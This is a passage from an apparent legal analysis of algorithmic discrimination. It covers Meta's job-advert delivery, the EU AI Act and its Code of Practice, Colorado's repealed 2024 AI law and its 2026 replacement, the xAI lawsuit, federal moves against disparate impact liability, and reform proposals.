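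The parties agreed numerical targets in January 2023. By the end of that year, the sex makeup of the actual audience had to differ from that of the eligible audience by no more than 10% for 91.7% of the adverts covered. For estimated race, the same limit applied to 81% of the adverts. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked the results.

Basileal Imana and colleagues tested the system in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). The system narrowed the gaps but raised the cost of reaching each person. They point out that the settlement lets Meta meet its targets by showing an advert to fewer men without showing it to more women. They also designed an alternative that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, which suggests that the extra expense was avoidable.

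The American system weakens any claim that the results in Europe are unavoidable. Showing people adverts that interest them may be a legitimate aim, but a court deciding whether Meta's method is necessary could ask why the company cannot correct the audience for a job advert in Rotterdam as it does for a housing advert in Chicago. Meta's main answer to the campaigners was that it doesn't allow advertisers to target job adverts by sex. That prevents an employer from excluding women but doesn't affect who the software then shows the advert to.

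### Would the same reasoning cover a careers chatbot?

Nobody had to find a woman who had missed out on a mechanic's job, because the Court of Justice had already accepted in *Feryn* that an employer can discriminate without an identified victim, and Dutch law allowed an organisation to bring the complaint.

Suppose a school leaver asks a chatbot which careers would suit her, and it suggests nursing and teaching but not engineering. Her case falls within the law at least as clearly as the Facebook adverts did. The Dutch General Equal Treatment Act expressly covers advice on choosing a career, as well as goods and services, and the EU's rule on access to vocational guidance could apply too. If she used the developer's own app, the developer provided the service, as Meta did, but she could complain about her school if it supplied the chatbot.

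The statistics would be harder to collect, because developers do not report how often their chatbots recommend engineering to women. Campaigners would have to run a paired test. Suppose they hold 200 conversations under women's names and 200 identical ones under men's names, and the chatbot suggests engineering in 20 of the women's conversations and 40 of the men's. If the names made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large in only about one in 200 such tests. A Dutch or French equality body could well treat this as enough to require the developer to explain the gap.

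A test like this would also be evidence of direct discrimination, since only the name changed. The developer could not then defend the result on the ground that users find the answers helpful. It would have to argue that suggesting engineering less often is not worse treatment. It could say that the user can always ask about engineering herself, but the fact that women on Facebook could also have found the mechanic vacancies on Indeed did not excuse Meta.

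In real conversations, users describe themselves. If more girls say they like working with children and more boys say they like machines, the chatbot can recommend different careers to girls and boys without using anyone's sex. This would at most be indirect discrimination. The developer would also have a better justification than Meta had, because the user asked for advice that suits her interests, while Facebook users did not ask the platform to guess which jobs they would click on. The developer's case would be weaker if it had never checked whether boys and girls with the same interests got the same suggestions. The Dutch institute's duty to monitor would require such a check, and OpenAI's study of users' names shows that a developer can run one on a large scale.

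### High-risk uses under the AI Act

The complainants needed almost two years to get an opinion that was not binding on Meta. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works more like product safety law. Companies must check certain systems before selling them, and regulators can act even if nobody has complained.

The strictest of these duties apply to uses that the Act lists as high-risk. The list includes software intended to filter job applications, evaluate candidates, "place targeted job advertisements", score credit or decide school admissions. Facebook's delivery software might qualify. Meta built it for adverts of every kind but requires advertisers to declare when they are advertising a job.

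The provider of a high-risk system must use data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will affect. It must examine the data for bias that could harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce that bias. If the system keeps learning in use, the provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs are fed back into it as data. That could easily happen with job adverts. If few women see adverts for mechanics, few women click on them, which makes the software more likely to stop showing them to women.

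These rules only partly fill the gaps in the lists of protected attributes. Their reference to discrimination prohibited by EU law still covers only listed grounds in certain fields. Their reference to fundamental rights is broader, because the Charter's list of grounds is open, but the Act does not say how a provider should look for bias against people who share a browser or an apartment number.

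A general-purpose chatbot is not normally high-risk under the Act, because the classification depends on the purpose its provider intends. But a company that repurposes a general-purpose system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The manager who asks a chatbot to choose the best five of 40 CVs could therefore make her employer responsible for documenting and testing a system whose training data it has never seen. These duties probably wouldn't apply to the careers chatbot, since it neither selects applicants nor decides who gets into a school.

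The duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them that year in a package of amendments known as the digital omnibus. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and lending, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts. Supporters of the delay said companies needed technical standards that were not ready. Until December 2027, anyone harmed by a biased hiring tool has to rely on the older laws.

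### Sensitive data for finding bias

A company cannot measure a gap between ethnic groups unless it knows or can estimate who belongs to which group. With limited exceptions, EU data protection law prohibits the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health, sexual orientation and some other traits. The prohibition does not cover sex or age, so Meta does not need an exception to check its job adverts for sex bias.

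Breeze, a Dutch dating app, suspected that its algorithm gave users with a migrant background or darker skin fewer chances of a match, and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could correct this. In September 2023 the institute replied that Breeze had to correct it. To measure the gap properly, however, the company would have needed data on its users' ethnic origin.

The AI Act's original text would not have helped, because it allowed only providers of high-risk systems to use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, and a dating app is not high-risk. The omnibus extends this permission to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The Commission had proposed relaxing the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council kept the stricter wording.

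A company can use the permission only if other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other companies, and delete them once it has corrected the bias. Privacy advocates worry that firms will collect lists of people's religion or ethnicity in the name of fairness, and that such lists could leak or be misused. The conditions reduce that danger but do not remove it. But a firm without such data can truthfully say that it has no evidence of racial bias, however biased its system is. The rule also doesn't supply the data it allows companies to use, so Breeze would still have to persuade its users to reveal their ethnic origin, or guess it.

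### Discrimination in the Code of Practice

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately, whatever customers use them for. Providers must keep technical documentation, including a description of any methods they used to detect bias in the training data. They must give it to regulators on request but don't have to publish it.

Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most advanced capabilities and has a significant effect on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to, for example, public safety or fundamental rights. Harmful bias and discrimination are among the examples of such risks in the Act's introductory text.

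The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote it for the Commission. The first draft, in November 2024, named large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk alongside cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. The third draft, in March 2025, moved discrimination to a list of additional risks that companies could consider. Members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the Act protested that this made protection of fundamental rights optional.

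The final Code, published on 10 July 2025, requires companies to assess four risks in every case: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination. A company must therefore consider discrimination but may conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind. Meta refused to sign the Code but is still bound by the Act.

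There is a reasonable argument for leaving discrimination off the compulsory list. A systemic risk has to be specific to the most capable models, and far weaker ones also discriminate. GPT-2, for example, associated African American English with insulting adjectives. Discrimination also depends heavily on how a model is used, so the employer or lender may be better placed than the developer to test for it. The argument for including discrimination is that the most capable models are also among the most widely used, so a fault in one can disadvantage the same applicant at many employers, and only the developer can correct it for all of them at once.

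### Who can get a remedy

Critics of the AI Act object that it regulates companies without giving injured people a right to compensation. Anyone can complain to a market surveillance authority, but the authority doesn't have to award compensation. People can also ask for an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system and significantly affected them. That doesn't help a woman who never saw a job advert, because nobody made a decision about her that she could ask about. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to obtain evidence and prove fault in claims over AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025.

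Defenders of the Act reply that Europeans already have remedies in other laws. The equality directives require each member state to provide effective sanctions for discrimination, and the directive on sex equality at work also requires compensation for people who have suffered a loss. The Act leaves these rights intact, and the records it requires companies to keep could help claimants prove their cases.

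Data protection law also gives people a right to find out what a company has done with their data. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a woman who was denied a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the check used her data. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the court held that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily. The same reasoning could cover a vendor that scores job applicants. People can claim compensation for distress as well as financial loss, but they must prove the harm. These rules also work better for a refused contract than for an advert someone never sees, because missing the advert may not affect any one person significantly enough for the rules to apply.

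Equality bodies can deal with harms that affect many people slightly. Two directives from 2024, which member states had to write into national law by June 2026, require these bodies to have enough resources and to be able to investigate suspected discrimination and take part in court cases. An equality body could then run the kind of test that Global Witness paid for and take the result to a judge who can make a binding order. But the directives let each country decide whether its equality body's own rulings are binding, so a government can limit the body to non-binding opinions of the kind Meta received.

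The AI Act will also help equality bodies obtain the documents companies must keep on high-risk systems, and ask for technical tests if the documents are not enough. This power does not cover a chatbot that only suggests careers. To investigate such a chatbot, an equality body would have to send it questions under different names or use its national powers to demand the developer's records.

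## Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law and the attack on effects tests

In May 2024, Colorado became the first American state to pass a comprehensive law on AI. Like the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, Senate Bill 24-205 required companies to look for discrimination in their software before anyone complained. The law never took effect. xAI and the federal government sued to block it, and in May 2026 the legislature replaced it with one that requires companies to tell people about automated decisions but not to check those decisions for bias.

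### What the 2024 Act required

Under the Act, an AI system caused algorithmic discrimination if its use led to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disadvantaged people because of a protected attribute. This definition covered both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The list of protected attributes was longer than Title VII's and included limited proficiency in English, reproductive health and veteran status.

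The main duties applied to high-risk systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a decision about someone's education, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, or government or legal services. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment at least once a year, describing the system's purpose and data, any such risk it posed, and what they had done about it. A developer that learned its system had probably discriminated had 90 days to tell the state's attorney general, who alone could enforce the Act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation.

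The definition of algorithmic discrimination exempted a company's testing of its own system for bias, and the use of a system solely to expand "an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". A university could therefore use software to find promising students at schools that rarely sent it applications, but this exemption did not cover using software to decide whom to admit.

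Governor Jared Polis signed the Act with reservations. In a statement quoted in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), he said that discrimination laws generally prohibit intentional conduct, whereas this one regulated the results of using AI "regardless of intent". Disparate impact law had done the same since *Griggs*. The new element was that employers would have had to search for disparities in advance. Under Title VII, an employer can wait until someone sues and then justify its test.

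### Compelled speech and vagueness

xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April 2026. Its main argument is that the Act would have compelled it to speak. The company says it designed Grok to follow only evidence and reason, and that it would have had to alter Grok's answers to match the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. It relies on *303 Creative v. Elenis* (2023), in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not make a web designer create wedding websites for same-sex couples.

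The strength of this argument depends on what the model is used for. A state that required Grok to reach a particular conclusion in an essay on racial justice would probably violate the First Amendment. But the duty of care applied to systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan, and a rating of "low" on a job application is closer to a hiring decision than to an essay. To show that the Act applied to it, xAI told the court that recruiters can use Grok to screen CVs and that mortgage brokers can use it to speed up underwriting. xAI's best reply is that the same weights produce both the essay and the rating, so changing how the model rates applications might also change what it writes in essays.

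xAI also called the Act unconstitutionally vague, because it did not adequately define terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" and "historical discrimination" and left the attorney general to decide what they meant. The developer of a general-purpose model has more reason to complain about this than a company that sells only hiring software, since it cannot list everything its customers might do. However, a developer had to guard only against risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system. The remaining claims include an objection to the Act's reach. It protected Colorado residents wherever a company built or ran its system, and xAI has no offices in the state.

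### Does preventing disparities mean sorting people by race?

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April. The Justice Department (2026) said the Act violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact. That clause of the Constitution forbids states to deny anyone equal treatment under the law.

Suppose a lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The Act required the lender to monitor its results and act on any risk of unlawful disparity, but did not order it to close the gap. Because the lender could not be sure whether the gap was unlawful until a court ruled, its safest course would be to adjust the model until the gap disappeared. The government's complaint, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, concludes that "demographic calibration becomes the standard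 for compliance". On this view, the state is responsible for race-based decisions that it pressures private companies to make. The department adds that the diversity exemption showed the state's real attitude, because it permitted discrimination for purposes Colorado approved of.

Colorado has not answered these arguments in court, because a judge suspended the case before its reply was due. Weiser would have been an awkward defender of the Act, because he had said in August 2025 that it was "really problematic" and needed fixing.

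Supporters of such laws reply that checking for disparities does not classify anyone. A lender that counts its approvals by race at the end of the year has not treated any applicant differently. The Act also required reasonable care rather than equal results, and its definition covered only an "unlawful" impact, so a lender with a good justification for its model had nothing to correct. xAI's complaint describes the exemption in its opening pages as covering discrimination intended to "increase diversity", and mentions only later that it concerned expanding applicant pools.

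The reply works well as a defense of counting outcomes by race. It is a less complete defense of what a company does next, because a lender that replaces its model after seeing the figures has acted on information about race. The government's argument would also apply to Title VII, which has put the same kind of pressure on employers for decades, so if that pressure is unconstitutional, much of American employment law is too.

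### The law that replaced it

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which Polis signed on 14 May, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. EPIC, a privacy group that favours strict rules, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk management programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. The bill also removed the diversity exemption, since the ban it qualified was gone.

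The new Act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must also affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. Workday's ratings would meet this test if an employer interviewed applicants in the order of their ratings, but not if its recruiters never opened them.

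Some software falls outside the Act even if it affects who gets a job. Advertising does not count as a consequential decision, so the Act would not cover a system that showed mechanics' vacancies almost entirely to men. It also does not cover a tool that only summarises information for a human reader, provided the tool produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. The Act might therefore exempt the CV summaries that led a simulated manager to favour white candidates in the experiment by Zollo and colleagues. The summaries that Nghiem and colleagues tested ended with a sentence on the applicant's fit for the job, which could bring the tool within the Act.

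When the Act applies, the deployer must give notice that it uses the technology. Within 30 days of a decision that goes against someone, it must explain the decision and the technology's part in it, and tell her how to find out the system's name, its developer and the kinds of personal data it used. She can correct factual errors in the data but not "opinions, predictions, scores". She can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the training and authority to overrule the system, must look at the primary evidence, and must not default to the system's output. That last condition may be hard to meet, because people in the University of Washington experiment adopted the bias of the recommendations they saw.

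A rejected applicant would learn from the notice that software played a part, but not what results it produced for anyone else. An employer could comply fully without calculating how many men and women its system selects.

### What happens to a general-purpose chatbot

The Act does not apply to technology that communicates with people in natural language to inform them, answer questions, make recommendations or generate content, if it meets two conditions. The technology must not be contracted, advertised, marketed, configured or intended for use in consequential decisions, and it must have an acceptable use policy that forbids using its output in such decisions.

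Suppose the manager who pastes 40 CVs into a chatbot and asks for the best five uses the consumer version of Grok. xAI says its consumer terms prohibit "high-stakes automated decisions" about matters such as employment, credit and housing. If the chatbot meets both conditions for the exclusion, her employer does not have to tell the 35 other applicants that it used a chatbot or offer them a review. If she uses a business version, which runs on the same model but whose terms do not expressly prohibit such decisions, the exclusion probably does not apply and the applicants are entitled to both.

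The exclusion could be narrower than this. Under the Act, the chatbot must not be intended "by a person" for consequential decisions, and the manager is a person who intends to use it for hiring. If courts read the phrase that way, the exclusion would not apply whenever someone knowingly uses a chatbot to choose between applicants. xAI's consumer terms may not satisfy the second condition either. They forbid automated decisions, but the Act requires a policy against using generated content in any consequential decision, including one a person makes with the chatbot's help.

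The 2024 Act also excluded chatbots that had a suitable use policy, but only until someone used one as a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Coverage therefore depended on how the employer used the chatbot, whereas under the new Act it may depend largely on what the developer wrote.

Developers have a fair argument for this exclusion. They cannot test a model for every use they forbid, and an employer that ignores the terms should bear the consequences. But the new Act already protects developers in that situation, because they only have to supply documentation for uses they marketed or agreed to. The exclusion takes the chatbot out of the Act altogether, which also frees the employer from telling applicants about it. An employer may therefore not have to give notice when it uses a chatbot that nobody designed or tested for hiring, even though it would if it bought a purpose-built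 hiring tool.

The employer remains liable under ordinary discrimination law in either case. Under the new Act, using automated technology is no defence, and complying with the Act does not excuse a violation of any other law.

### Dividing the fault

When a decision is challenged as discriminatory under state law and covered technology materially influenced it, the court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how much each was to blame. The developer is liable only to the extent that the deployer used the system as the developer intended, documented, marketed, configured or agreed.

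Suppose a rejected applicant wins $100,000, and the court finds the vendor 70% at fault for a biased ranking tool and the employer 30% at fault for ignoring warnings about it. The vendor owes $70,000 and the employer $30,000. If the vendor is bankrupt, the applicant may never collect the $70,000, because the Act does not itself make each company liable for the whole amount, though other Colorado law may. If the employer had used the tool for a purpose the vendor never intended, such as choosing tenants for staff housing, the vendor would owe nothing.

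The two companies cannot easily shift these shares by contract. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a clause is void if it makes one company cover liability for the other's part in the discrimination. A vendor therefore can't use its greater bargaining power to make customers pay for a fault in its product.

In *Mobley*, Judge Lin had to treat Workday as its customers' agent before applicants could sue it. The Colorado Act states directly that a developer "may be held liable", but it is clearer about how to divide fault than about when a developer can be at fault. Because the Act also says that it creates no new right to sue, a developer could argue that it is liable only if the state's older discrimination statute already covered it.

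A company that supplies a general-purpose model to a recruitment firm will usually fall outside this arrangement. The Act does not count the company as a developer if an unaffiliated firm changed the technology's intended use by modifying it, or built it into a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. If the bias came from the original training, the recruitment firm could be held responsible for a bias that only its supplier can fix.

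### The rules and the lawsuit in late 2026

The attorney general has to adopt rules under the Act before it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, his office proposed a first version on 11 August, revised it on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. The revised draft includes a presumption about when technology materially influences a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) criticised this presumption as broader than the statute and asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", and Crenshaw objected that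 this promise was not binding. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

The new Act may take effect in January before the attorney general can punish anyone for violating it. On 27 April, after xAI, the Justice Department and Weiser had agreed to a pause, a federal magistrate judge barred Weiser from enforcing the 2024 Act or any replacement passed in the same legislative session. The bar covers everything companies do until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI must make that request within 28 days of the final rules, and had not done so by mid-November. In the meantime, applicants can sue under older discrimination laws.

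EPIC thinks the repeal may make some or all of the lawsuit's claims moot. The repeal removed the main provisions that the equal protection claim challenged, the duty to prevent disparate impact and the diversity exemption. xAI could still object to the required disclosures as compelled speech, but courts usually give governments more room to demand factual information about a product than to dictate opinions.

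### Federal enforcement without disparate impact

The Justice Department's case against Colorado is part of a wider campaign against disparate impact liability. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it "to the maximum degree possible", to reconsider cases and settlements that relied on it, and to explore whether federal law overrides state laws that impose it. The order cannot repeal the disparate impact provisions that Congress added to Title VII in 1991, so rejected applicants can still sue under them, but they will get less help from the EEOC. According to a memo obtained by the Associated Press, the agency told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025.

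The change with the most immediate legal effect came in December 2025, when the Justice Department deleted its rule against disparate impact under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. Title VI prohibits race discrimination by organisations that receive federal money, but the statute itself bans only intentional discrimination. Agencies had added rules against disparate impact, which only they could enforce after the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals could not sue under them. If a police force funded by the department now uses a model that wrongly flags more Black residents, and nobody intended this, Title VI offers those residents no obvious remedy.

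In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued two opinions. The first concluded that the EEOC's Title VII guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone and pressure employers to make decisions by race. Under that opinion, disparate impact would remain only as a way to "smoke out" intentional discrimination that an employer has hidden. This narrower test would be of little use against an AI model. If a screening tool marks down applicants for writing in African American English and nobody at the company knew, there is no hidden intention to find. The second opinion concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not ban disparate impact at all. The Supreme Court has never decided that question, so a borrower can still argue that the Act does ban it. Federal officials generally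 follow the office's opinions, but courts are not required to.

The administration also turned to consumer protection law. In a December 2025 executive order, it claimed that Colorado's 2024 Act "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid disparities, and told the Federal Trade Commission to explain when state laws that require changes to truthful outputs conflict with the federal ban on deceptive practices. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that a federal proposal still named the Colorado Act as an example in July 2026, two months after the Act was repealed. In August, the FTC issued its policy statement, which sets out how the agency reads the law. If that reading conflicted with a state statute, a court would have to decide whether federal law overrides the statute.

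The theory behind the order treats a model's prediction as a fact, so any change made to narrow a racial gap makes it false. That makes sense for a question with a known answer, such as who signed the Declaration of Independence, but less sense for a score that predicts whether someone will be a good welder. Two models can give the same applicant different scores without either score being false, and a score that closely matches past managers' ratings will also reproduce any prejudice in those ratings.

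### Ricci and Callais

Supreme Court decisions do bind other courts, and the most important one for employers is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave promotion exams in its fire department. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of Black and 20% of Hispanic candidates, and no Black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact claim. White firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

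The Court ruled for them, five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment, and that an employer can justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. A large gap between groups is not enough, so the city also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. It had neither. The majority did not decide whether disparate impact law is itself constitutional. Justice Scalia, concurring, wrote that the law puts "a racial thumb on the scales" and that the Court would one day have to settle its conflict with equal protection.

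*Louisiana v. Callais* (April 2026) concerned the Voting Rights Act, which Congress had amended in 1982 to let voters challenge an election map for its results without proving a discriminatory purpose. After lower courts found that Louisiana's congressional map probably diluted Black votes, the state drew a second district with a Black majority, and other voters challenged it. The Supreme Court ruled that the alleged dilution did not justify the new district, and said courts should focus on evidence of present-day intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan dissented, arguing that the majority was turning Congress's effects test into a test of purpose. Five weeks later, a majority of the justices referred in an unsigned order to "our colorblind Constitution". Banks and colleagues say the Court had never before referred to a colorblind Constitution approvingly.

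*Callais* does not change Title VII or the Fair Housing Act, and the Court's 2015 ruling in *Inclusive Communities* that housing law covers disparate impact still stands. Banks and colleagues fear that courts will extend the reasoning in *Callais* to these laws anyway. The Voting Rights Act is one of Congress's plainest instructions to decision-makers to pay attention to racial effects. If even that instruction could not justify taking race into account, they argue, weaker ones may not either. The Court could strike down the other effects tests, or it could reinterpret them to require evidence of intent, which would leave the statutes in place but make them useless against most AI models.

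### An employer finds a gap in its model

Suppose an employer can screen 500 white and 500 Black applicants with either of two models. Neither uses race as an input, and each would select 330 people.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| White applicants selected | 200 | 180 |
| Black applicants selected | 130 | 150 |
| Black rate divided by white rate | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Selected applicants able to do the job | 264 | 254 |

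The employer has been using A. It finds the gap and considers switching to B, which is slightly less accurate but passes the four-fifths rule.

If the employer keeps A, a Black applicant can bring a disparate impact claim. The employer would justify A by its accuracy, and the applicant would offer B as a less discriminatory alternative. She might lose at that step, because B selects ten fewer able people and the statute doesn't specify how much accuracy an employer has to give up.

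If the employer switches from A to B, at least 20 white applicants whom A would have selected will not get interviews. One of them could sue for disparate treatment and cite *Ricci*. The employer would then need strong evidence that keeping A was unlawful, but the better A predicts performance, the weaker that evidence is. An employer can therefore safely abandon a useless model, but if the model predicts well and has unequal effects, the employer may face a plausible lawsuit whether it keeps the model or replaces it.

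The employer could avoid this difficulty by choosing its model early enough. The *Ricci* majority said that Title VII allows an employer to consider, before it gives a test, how to design one that is fair to people of every race. New Haven's mistake was to discard the results after candidates had studied for months and taken the exams. Banks and colleagues accept that courts might limit *Ricci* to such circumstances. If they do, an employer that compares both models on old applications before using either would be in a much stronger position than one that switches after scoring this year's applicants. This distinction is harder to apply to a firm that rents a general-purpose model and changes the version or the prompt every few months, since each change comes after one group of applicants and before the next.

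Banks and colleagues nevertheless think that courts could treat both switching to B and retraining A on reweighted data as racial discrimination, unless the employer was correcting intentional discrimination. They think courts might realistically read the Constitution this way, though they consider it a bad reading. Companies would then have a reason not to measure disparities, because once a firm has seen the gap, any choice of model raises the question of whether race influenced it. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang had already argued in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that current law would probably treat most technical methods of making models fairer as affirmative action.

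Pauline Kim, a law professor, disagrees in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022). She argues that lawyers who try to justify such methods as affirmative action have skipped the question of whether the methods discriminate against anyone. Building a model involves many choices about data, targets and settings, and no version is the neutral baseline. In the example, a white applicant whom B rejects was never entitled to A, and B would give him the same score if he were Black and submitted the same application. In Kim's view, knowing about race while designing a model is not the same as classifying applicants by race, so it should not trigger the strictest constitutional test.

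Her argument is strongest when an employer chooses between finished models, neither of which uses any applicant's race. It is weaker if the developer gives more weight to training examples from Black workers, because race is then used in training, though the model still does not use it when scoring applicants. Her argument cannot justify separate pass marks for each race, which Congress prohibited in 1991.

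The colourblind argument is that the right to equal treatment belongs to each person, not to groups. The 20 white applicants did nothing wrong, and they lost their interviews because an employer thought too many people of their race were succeeding. The employer's good motive doesn't change what happened to them. Nor does it matter that the new model never saw anyone's race, because that would not excuse an employer that switched models to select fewer Black applicants. Those who take this view also don't trust officials and judges to decide which racial preferences are benign, since people have defended many harmful ones as good for society. They think a law that treats unequal results as suspicious will push cautious employers towards quotas, because such results can have many causes besides discrimination.

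Defenders of effects tests have the most trouble answering the comparison with an employer who wants fewer Black workers. If that employer may not choose a neutral model for racial reasons, they have to explain why an employer trying to narrow a racial gap may. Their usual answer is that the law should distinguish between maintaining a racial hierarchy and dismantling one, but the Court has repeatedly rejected that distinction. A narrower answer is that the second employer is correcting a faulty measure. Dropping the diploma rule at Duke Power also changed which race got the better jobs, yet few people would say that it discriminated against white workers, because the diploma measured nothing useful. A supporter of colourblindness can accept this, since the company had a good reason to drop the rule that had nothing to do with race. The two sides therefore disagree most about models that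 work but still leave a racial gap.

Such cases may be less common than the example suggests. Developers can often build several models that are about equally accurate but select different people, and a firm that picks the one with the smallest racial gap loses little or no accuracy. Its choice is easier to defend as good practice, although a strict supporter of colourblindness would still object that the firm used race to choose between models.

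The constitutional attack also threatens protections for some attributes much more than others. Courts apply their strictest test to government classifications by race and national origin, a milder one to those by sex, and a very lenient one to those by age. A law that pressed employers to correct a model's bias against people over forty would be fairly safe under the Equal Protection Clause, even if its provisions on race were vulnerable.

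The Supreme Court may soon decide when a neutral rule with a racial purpose is lawful. In 2024 it declined to hear a challenge to a selective Virginia high school's new admissions policy. The school had adopted the policy partly to admit a more diverse class, but the policy did not consider any applicant's race. Justice Alito dissented, arguing that such a policy can be intentional discrimination. In October 2026 the Court accepted a similar case from Montgomery County, Maryland, where Asian American families say that the county redesigned admission to its selective school programmes to reduce their children's share of the places. If the Court rules for the families, a white applicant rejected by model B could argue that he was treated as their children were. If it rules for the county, employers will have a much better argument that they may consider a model's racial effects when deciding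 whether to use it.

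## Proposals to extend or replace the list of protected attributes

Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how much discrimination law needs to change for AI. Some would keep the existing law but make it easier to sue. Others would lengthen the list of protected attributes or make it open-ended, regulate how companies train models, or drop groups and protect everyone in the same way. These proposals differ most in what an injured person would have to prove.

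### Leave the law alone and sue over results

*The Litigation Solution*, an article on the website of the International Center for Law and Economics, an American research centre, opposes laws that specify how developers must make their models fair. It argues that regulators cannot define bias objectively in advance, and that rules based on one definition would reduce accuracy, privacy or innovation and protect the largest companies from competition. It proposes instead that, once someone has been harmed, courts apply the existing tests of disparate treatment and disparate impact to what the model did. Claimants would then have the same burden of proof that Derek Mobley has now.

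Kim and Eisler (2026), in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, argue that those tests suit software better than people. An expert can rerun a model on the same applications with one fact changed, which is impossible with a manager's judgement. A court can measure the gap between groups without understanding how the model works. A claimant can propose a different model as a less discriminatory alternative, but has no equivalent to propose for a manager's judgement. Kim and Eisler add that an employer will struggle to justify a model it cannot explain.

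They overstate two of these advantages. They accept that a language model's individual answers vary, but say that its averages are stable, citing the test by An and colleagues on about 361,000 CVs. The averages are stable for one version of a model with one prompt, but other experiments found that the size and even the direction of a bias changed with the version, the question and the wording. An employer may also be able to justify using a model without explaining how it works, by showing that people it scores highly do the job better.

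One objection is that few people have sued successfully. In *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, Chien, Zink and Chen (2025) analysed 15 American civil enforcement actions, a category in which they included class actions and individual lawsuits. Kim and Eisler reply that the obstacle is claimants' lack of information rather than a gap in the law. They would require companies that use algorithms to report outcomes by protected attribute, and would let regulators demand total results without seeing source code.

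Their third reform would let testers sue after sending fictitious applications to a model. In *Havens Realty v. Coleman* (1982), the Supreme Court allowed a Black tester who did not want a flat to sue a housing company that had falsely told her it had no vacancies. She could sue because the Fair Housing Act gave her a right to truthful information about vacancies. But a fictitious applicant has no rights, so the organisation that invented it would have to show its own injury. In 2024 the Court called *Havens* "an unusual case" and said it had been careful not to extend it.

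This approach, favored by people who want the fewest new rules for AI, also depends on disparate impact law, which the federal government is trying to abolish.

### Make each company disclose and test

In *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) also doubt that a legislature can define a fair result in advance, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use. They therefore specify what information each company should collect and disclose, rather than require a minimum ratio between groups' selection rates.

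Providers, the companies that make a model available to others, would study how their training choices affect later uses and disclose which companies use the model and for what. If a lender and an employer build on the same model, a fault in it could lead both to reject the same person. An investigator who knew that both companies used the model could trace the rejections to that fault.

Deployers would disclose which social groups their users belong to, what those users do with the system, and how it stores and uses information about them. They would also evaluate the system in several ways, because each method misses something. A developer's benchmark can compare groups before release, but only on tasks the developer thought of. User reports reveal problems in practice, but people are more likely to report an insult than the absence of women from pictures of scientists. An outside auditor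 with a large sample of past outputs could find that absence.

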